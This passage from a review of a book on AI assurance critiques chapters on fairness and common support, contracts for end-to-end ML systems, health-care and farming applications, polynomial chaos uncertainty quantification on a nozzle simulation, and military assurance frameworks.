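Svetovidov and colleagues also concluded that the number of internet users would be a good output for a future AI model, with the other variables as inputs. This doesn't follow, because a team chooses a model's output according to what it needs to predict. They also didn't test an AI system in the experiment. Their broader idea of comparing an opaque model with a causal graph is still reasonable, though the comparison depends on the quality of the graph. For example, if a model that predicts hospital readmission relies heavily on a patient's bed number, a doctor who sees no causal route from beds to readmission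 has reason to question the model.

### Common support and fairness

Svetovidov and colleagues also claim that common support can address fairness and ethics by itself, because it ensures diversity in who receives which treatment. But the assumption only requires each person's probability of receiving a treatment to be above zero and below one. A hospital would satisfy it by making follow-up calls to 99% of its English-speaking patients and 1% of the others.

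A stricter threshold doesn't solve this. The overlap check in PyWhy's *dowhy.causal_refuters package* accepts only propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9 by default. It would reject the hospital's rates but accept rates of 89% for one group and 11% for another. The check is meant to show where the data allow a reliable comparison and doesn't assess who deserves treatment.

A fair policy can also violate common support. For example, a doctor is right never to prescribe an antibiotic to patients without a bacterial infection, but this gives those patients no chance of receiving the treatment. Common support is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for fairness. It does help researchers estimate whether a treatment works equally well for different groups.

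### Contracts for whole systems

A good model can still fail in use because a sensor stops sending data or a server runs out of capacity. In *Coordination-aware assurance for end-to-end machine learning systems*, Truong considers systems whose parts belong to several organisations, with a customer supplying the data, one company running the model and another renting out the computers.

Truong's abbreviation R3E stands for four attributes of such a system:

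- Robustness is the ability to cope with errors, such as faulty data.
- Reliability is the ability to work as specified, for example by being available 99% of the time.
- Resilience is the ability to keep up required functions in adversity, such as a hardware failure or an attack.
- Elasticity is the ability to stretch when demand changes and then return to normal.

The boundaries between categories are not always clear. Truong lists imbalanced data under robustness and biased data under resilience, but a dataset with too few patients from one group could be described as either imbalanced or biased.

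A system can be worse than any of its components. If it needs three components that fail independently and are each available 99% of the time, it is available only about 97% of the time (0.99³). Truong therefore wants engineers to set requirements for the whole system as well as its parts, and to link them in a "quality of analytics chain".

The chain combines three kinds of contract. A data contract might set a minimum level of completeness for the incoming data. A machine-learning contract sets the accuracy of the results, given that level of completeness and a certain volume of data. A service contract limits the time between sending a batch of data and receiving the result.

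Suppose a factory promises to deliver at least 98% of its sensor readings, and the model's provider promises 95% accuracy as long as the factory does so. If accuracy falls to 90% while only 80% of the readings arrive, the provider has not broken its promise, and the engineers know to check the sensors first. Like a claim in an assurance case, the accuracy promise holds only in a stated context.

Such contracts are harder to enforce than to write. Data can be complete but wrong, for instance if every reading is in the wrong unit. A computer can time responses automatically, but measuring accuracy requires knowing the right answers, so the provider may need experts to check a sample of the results.

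Truong proposes acting on the contracts by treating parts of the system as "R3E objects", which operators can monitor and adjust. Which parts qualify depends on a person's role. For example, a developer may see nothing to adjust in a finished model, but an operator can still move it to a faster computer. Each subsystem has its own controls, and a central process coordinates them so that a change in one part doesn't violate a contract elsewhere.

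Truong illustrates the approach with software that classifies the elements of digital building models to speed up design and check that the models conform to requirements. The initial version was built on Amazon's cloud services, and Truong sketches a new design. Customers care more about accuracy than speed, because they need a reliable design and can wait for the answer. The provider can therefore use cheap spare cloud capacity, even though the cloud company can take it back, and keep expensive graphics processors for customers willing to pay more.

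The analysis also leads Truong to separate the initial processing of data from the extraction of features, the details that the model uses to classify an element. The amount of detail extracted from a 3D drawing affects accuracy, cost and speed, so operators need to be able to adjust it separately. The system also needs a new component to select data sources by their trustworthiness, completeness and timeliness, because the existing design treats its sources as fixed.

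Truong reports no measurements of accuracy, response time or cost for the new design, and leaves the tools to later work. The example lists requirements that an engineer could easily overlook, but there is no evidence yet that the contracts catch failures that ordinary monitoring misses. An engineer could test this by running the same system with and without the contracts, deliberately removing data or shutting down a server, and comparing how quickly the operators find the fault.

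## Applications in health care, agriculture, economics, engineering and policy

Chapters 11 to 16, and chapter 5 on global effects, each consider how to assure the AI used in a particular field or decision. Most of their proposals, like Truong's contracts, still need testing. Chapter 13 reports a full numerical experiment, but on a nozzle rather than an AI system. In the table, the rows for chapters 5, 11, 15 and 16 are based on the section headings in the book's table of contents, and those for chapters 12 and 14 are based on the abstracts.

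| Chapter | What needs assurance | What the chapter offers | Work with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The worldwide effects of assurance itself | A model of those effects | Headings include modelling and results |
| 11 | Economic predictions used in policy | Explainability methods and ways to reduce bias | No heading for an experiment |
| 12 | Connected devices and predictive analytics in health care | Rules for developers and vendors as well as doctors | None in the abstract |
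| 13 | Computer simulations of engineering designs | Two statistical methods and a combination of them | 100 simulations of a nozzle |
| 14 | Maps that tell farm machinery what to apply where | Designing explanations together with farmers | None in the abstract |
| 15 | AI on "smart farms" and in agricultural economics | Data-driven farming and its policy implications | Unclear from the headings |
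| 16 | Policy based on little-used government data | Trends learned from a dataset | Headings include a dataset and features |

### Health care and surveillance

A panopticon is a prison, designed by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in which a guard can watch any cell and the inmates never know whether anyone is watching. In chapter 12, Kuiler and McNeely apply the idea to the Internet of Things, the growing network of everyday devices that collect and send data. They think such devices, combined with predictive analytics, could reduce or worsen health disparities in poor and underserved communities.

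A hospital that predicts readmissions might send heart patients home with a monitor. A patient who lives hours from the nearest clinic may get help sooner. But a patient without a reliable internet connection will send few readings, and a model that treats missing readings as a sign of good health will rank that patient as low risk. Patients who do send readings give up some privacy and may not know who else sees their data.

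Kuiler and McNeely argue that people and AI systems working in such a network can't solve the problems of marginalised communities alone, and they call for "actively engaged and empathetic governance". They also want regulation to cover the professional conduct of software developers, data specialists and device vendors as well as the ethics of doctors. The second demand is more useful because a regulator could turn it into a rule, while empathy would be much harder to enforce. A negligent doctor can lose their licence, but a developer whose model misreads a silent monitor usually doesn't have one.

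### Two approaches to precision farming

Chapter 14 discusses a kind of precision agriculture in which farm machinery follows "prescription maps". Technology companies make these maps by training models on data they collect from farms. Posadas and colleagues say that farmers save money and use fewer resources this way, but that the companies have much more power than the farmers. Farmers who can't tell how a company uses their data can't make informed decisions about their own work, and policymakers have the same difficulty.

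Few researchers have asked farmers what they need. On the poster that shares the chapter's title, Posadas and colleagues counted fewer than ten studies of AI assurance in agriculture, of which few involved tests with agricultural experts and none with agricultural workers. The poster recommends designing systems with smallholders, in several languages and for different levels of literacy, and allowing for the hardware and data that farms have. Its short rubric for judging explanations includes whether they help the intended audience to "gain insight and improve upon their model". That criterion suits developers better than farmers, who usually have no model to improve.

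Explanations also do little about the imbalance of power. A farmer who understands a map perfectly may still be unable to move years of field data to a competing company, because that takes a contract or a law on who controls the data. Gardezi, Adereti and colleagues (2022), in *In Pursuit of Responsible Innovation for Precision Agriculture Technologies*, used focus groups and a survey to study software that gives farmers site-specific recommendations. Ayorinde Ogunyiola, one of chapter 14's authors, also worked on the study. The researchers found that the software distributes benefits and burdens unevenly among farmers and changes who does which work. They recommended that developers include farmers in open deliberation when redesigning it.

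Chapter 15 covers much of the same ground with a focus on data, and includes sections on AI for smart farms, data-driven farming and policy. *Applications of Machine Learning For Precision Agriculture and Smart Farming* (Gurrapu, Sikder and colleagues, 2021), from Batarseh's own group, linked the agricultural supply chain to international trade and measures of the global economy. A model at that scale can help a government plan imports even if it doesn't help individual farmers decide how to manage their fields.

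Both approaches are necessary. A farmer can understand why a map recommends less nitrogen and still lose money because the recommendation is wrong. Farmers at least have a fairly good way to test the map, which is to follow it on some randomly chosen strips of a field, use the normal rate on the others, and compare the harvests. The comparison shows whether the map is worth paying for, though not the right nitrogen rate for each square metre.

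### Economic forecasts, government records and global effects

Chapter 11 reviews common explainability methods and ways to reduce bias in economic prediction. Both are harder to apply when a forecast can change what it predicts. If a model forecasts a recession and the central bank cuts interest rates in time to prevent it, the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful. An explanation can also mislead policymakers. It may show that the model relied on the number of building permits, but that doesn't mean issuing more permits would create jobs.

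Chapter 16 concerns "dark data", which organisations hold but don't use. ITIF (2021), a US technology think tank, says that much valuable government data is trapped in contracts, invoices, policies and meeting minutes, even after agencies moved from paper to electronic files. Programs that process language can now extract it. The chapter describes a dataset, the features created from it and the trends a model learned, and ends with the ethics of using AI in public policy.

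For a use like this, assurance has to begin with the extraction. Suppose a program reads each field of an invoice correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent. It will read a ten-field invoice without error only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), so almost one in five invoices will contain an error. Old documents also reflect the purposes of the people who wrote them. Minutes record what a committee agreed to write down, and a model trained on them may learn little about the objections.

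Chapter 5 models the effects of AI assurance on the whole world. Such a model could easily have the same problem as chapter 8's state-law experiment. Countries that test AI thoroughly are probably also richer and better governed, so the effects of wealth could be mistaken for effects of assurance. The model also requires a measure of how much assurance each country has, which the editors' definition doesn't provide.

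### How polynomial chaos works

Chapter 13 covers uncertainty quantification, which calculates how uncertainty in a model's inputs affects its outputs. Engineers often simulate a design with one fixed value for each input, although no two real devices or operating days are identical. The simplest way to account for this variation is the Monte Carlo method, which runs the simulation many times with randomly drawn inputs and examines the spread of the results. Kumar and colleagues say this usually takes at least 10,000 runs, which is more than a year of computing if each run takes an hour.

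Polynomial chaos replaces the slow simulation with a formula that a computer can evaluate almost instantly:

Y ≈ Σ *c*ₖΨₖ(ξ)

Here Y is the output, ξ stands for the uncertain inputs on a standard scale, the Ψₖ are fixed polynomials, and the *c*ₖ are coefficients the engineer has to find. The name, which is unrelated to chaos theory, comes from a 1938 paper by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who later warned about giving machines the wrong purpose. Wiener's version was for normally distributed inputs, and later researchers extended it to other distributions.

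The polynomials are chosen to be orthonormal, which means that the product of two different ones averages 0 over the distribution of the inputs and the square of each one averages 1. The first polynomial, Ψ₀, is 1. The mean of Y is therefore the constant coefficient *c*₀, and the variance is the sum of the squares of the other coefficients. The variance formula in the chapter's preprint also contains the squared polynomials, which can be left out because each averages 1 over the inputs.

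Suppose a simulation calculates how many degrees an electronic part heats up, and the only uncertain input is the electrical load. Let ξ be the load's distance from its average in standard deviations, and assume that it follows a normal distribution. The first three polynomials are then 1, ξ and (ξ² − 1)/√2. The engineer runs the simulation three times:

- With ξ = −1, the part heats up by 9 degrees.
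- With ξ = 0, it heats up by 10 degrees.
- With ξ = 1, it heats up by 13 degrees.

The third polynomial is zero at both −1 and 1, so the first and last runs give *c*₀ − *c*₁ = 9 and *c*₀ + *c*₁ = 13. Therefore *c*₀ = 11 and *c*₁ = 2. The middle run gives 11 − *c*₂/√2 = 10, so *c*₂ = √2. The mean is 11 degrees, the variance is 2² + (√2)² = 6, and the standard deviation is about 2.4 degrees. An engineer who had run the simulation only at the average load would have expected 10 degrees, one degree below the true average. These results assume that a quadratic curve describes the simulation well.

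The coefficients also show how much each input contributes to the variance. If a second, independent input adds a term 3ξ₂, the variance rises from 6 to 15, and the new input accounts for 60% of it. Engineers use these shares, called Sobol' indices, to decide which input to measure or control more carefully.

The main drawback is the number of terms. With *n* inputs and polynomials up to order *p*, there are (*n* + *p*)!/(*n*!*p*!) coefficients, which is 3 for the electronic part and 120 for seven inputs and order three.

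The chapter's second method, Kriging, began in geology in 1951 as a way to estimate what lies between sampled locations. It starts from a general trend and corrects that trend using the errors at nearby points where the answer is known. It also calculates each prediction's uncertainty, which grows with distance from the known points. Kumar and colleagues combine the two methods, using polynomial chaos for the trend and Kriging for the local corrections.

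### The supersonic nozzle

Kumar and colleagues tested the combined method on a case that comes with SU2, a free program for simulating fluid flow. A heavy silicone vapour flows through a nozzle 12.3 cm long, which narrows to a throat 8.4 mm high and then widens again. The vapour enters below the speed of sound and leaves at about 1.5 times that speed.

Seven inputs were uncertain, and every value within each range was equally likely.

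| Input | Central value | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Inlet pressure | 904,388 Pa | ±5% |
| Inlet temperature | 542.13 K | ±1% |
| Ratio of specific heats | 1.01767 | ±1% |
| Gas constant | 35.17 J/(kg·K) | ±2% |
| Viscosity | 0.0000121 Pa·s | ±2% |
| Thermal conductivity | 0.0305 W/(m·K) | ±2% |
| Acentric factor (a measure of molecular shape) | 0.524 | ±5% |

They say ordinary polynomial chaos of order three would have needed 240 simulations, two for each of the 120 coefficients. They ran 100, choosing the inputs with a method that spreads them evenly over their ranges. Along the centre of the nozzle, temperature varied most, density varied a little, and pressure and Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) hardly varied. The standard deviations of pressure, temperature and Mach number were highest at the outlet, but that of density was lower there. The average results followed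 much the same pattern as the single run with fixed inputs.

The case shows that engineers can use the method with an existing simulator, but it doesn't show that 100 runs are enough, because Kumar and colleagues report no comparison with 240 runs or a large Monte Carlo sample. They also introduce Sobol' indices but give none for the nozzle, so the reader doesn't learn which input caused the variation in temperature.

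The ratio of specific heats is a likely source of the spread in the results. The chapter treats its 1% variation as minor, but the ratio is barely above 1, and many gas calculations depend on how far it exceeds 1. That excess ranges from about 0.0075 to 0.0279, so the vapour's heat capacity, which depends on it, varies almost fourfold. The ranges are assumed rather than measured, so an engineer would want to check this one before trusting the spread.

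Kumar and colleagues also suggest treating the standard deviation as a safety bound, which is risky. If the outputs follow a normal distribution, about one result in six will be more than one standard deviation above the mean, so a part that fails at that level would fail far too often. Safety usually depends on the extremes of a distribution, where a formula fitted to 100 runs is least reliable.

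### From simulations to learned models

The method needs only the simulator's inputs and outputs, so an engineer could also apply it to a trained neural network. The hospital could use it to estimate how much the readmission model's risk score would change if blood pressure readings were off by a few points.

But there is usually little reason to use polynomial chaos for this. Its purpose is to avoid running a slow simulator thousands of times, and a trained model of this kind is fast. The hospital could run its model 10,000 times with random measurement errors in a few seconds. The polynomials would also often fit badly, because they work best on smooth functions and many learned models have abrupt jumps. For example, a model built from decision trees may give the same score for every blood pressure up to 140 and a different score above it.

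The number of inputs is another obstacle. Even a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and a polynomial of order three in those inputs would need about 81 million coefficients. No one could set realistic ranges for the pixels one at a time either, because a recognizable picture depends on how the pixels vary together.

More fundamentally, a flow simulator is based on equations that physicists have tested for well over a century, so it makes sense to concentrate on errors in the inputs. With a learned model, the bigger worry is usually that the model itself is wrong, especially about cases unlike its training data. Propagating input errors through the model does not measure that error.

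Kriging is more helpful here because its uncertainty grows as a case gets further from the known points. A readmission model with this property could refer unusual patients to a nurse. In chapter 13, Kumar and colleagues replace the simulator with a formula they fitted to data. This formula is also a learned model, so it needs the same kind of testing as any other. They could have run a few dozen extra simulations and checked how well the formula predicted their results.

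### Defence

The publisher's description of the book lists "ensuring soldiers' safety in the battlefield" among the problems that the book's methods can help with, but none of the sixteen chapters is devoted to defence. In their earlier survey, Batarseh and colleagues noted that much early work on verification and validation concerned military simulations. They also said that assurance is especially difficult in real time, which matters a great deal in defence.

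Some of the book's general methods would be useful to a military engineer. Chapter 1 includes resilience against adversaries in its definition of assurance, which is relevant because an armed force can expect its enemies to try to fool its systems. Outlier detection could flag a failing sensor, and Truong's contracts could help when several contractors build one system. But no chapter works through a military case, where test data are scarce and the enemy deliberately changes tactics.

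Chapter 8 states that ethics gives way to safety in military uses. This is reasonable for some systems. The crew of a ship under missile attack has seconds to respond, and stopping the missile matters more than a full explanation of how the defence system identified it. But the claim fails as a general rule because it doesn't specify whose safety is meant. A targeting system that fires sooner may protect the soldiers who use it and kill more civilians. How much risk an army may shift from its own soldiers to civilians is an ethical question, and the laws of war restrict what it may do.

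*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a more recent proposal from inside the US Department of Defense, keeps ethics within assurance. It defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. The definition covers the system's whole life, but only while the system operates within its defined scope. The assurance process must take account of the department's ethical principles for AI. "Harm" includes damage to individuals, society and the environment as well as to the mission, so a civilian death counts as a harm even when the mission succeeds.

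The framework uses assurance cases and has three phases:

- To prepare, the developers describe the system and its scope, including foreseeable misuse. They break the main claim into smaller ones and decide what evidence each of them needs.
- To establish assurance, they test the system, fix what they find and test again, until the relevant stakeholders accept the case for the main claim.
- To maintain it, they monitor the system in use and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when new risks appear.

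One of the framework's examples shows why a single assurance case for the whole system is useful. A security team looks for familiar software vulnerabilities in a robot, and a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Both approve the robot, but neither has checked whether an enemy could cause a dangerous movement by altering what its sensors detect. In an assurance case, the developers would have to explain why the two approvals together make the robot safe, which would make the gap easier to see.

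Kapusta and colleagues leave the hardest decisions to others, setting no acceptable level of risk or performance and prescribing no test methods. They acknowledge that programmes will need more detail before they can apply the framework. Developers must set the criteria by which stakeholders express their confidence, so a developer under pressure to deliver can choose easy ones. The paper presents the framework as a way to field AI faster without overlooking critical risks, but it reports no trial on a real system. The department could try the framework on a few systems that have already passed the usual separate reviews and count any serious faults that the reviewers missed.
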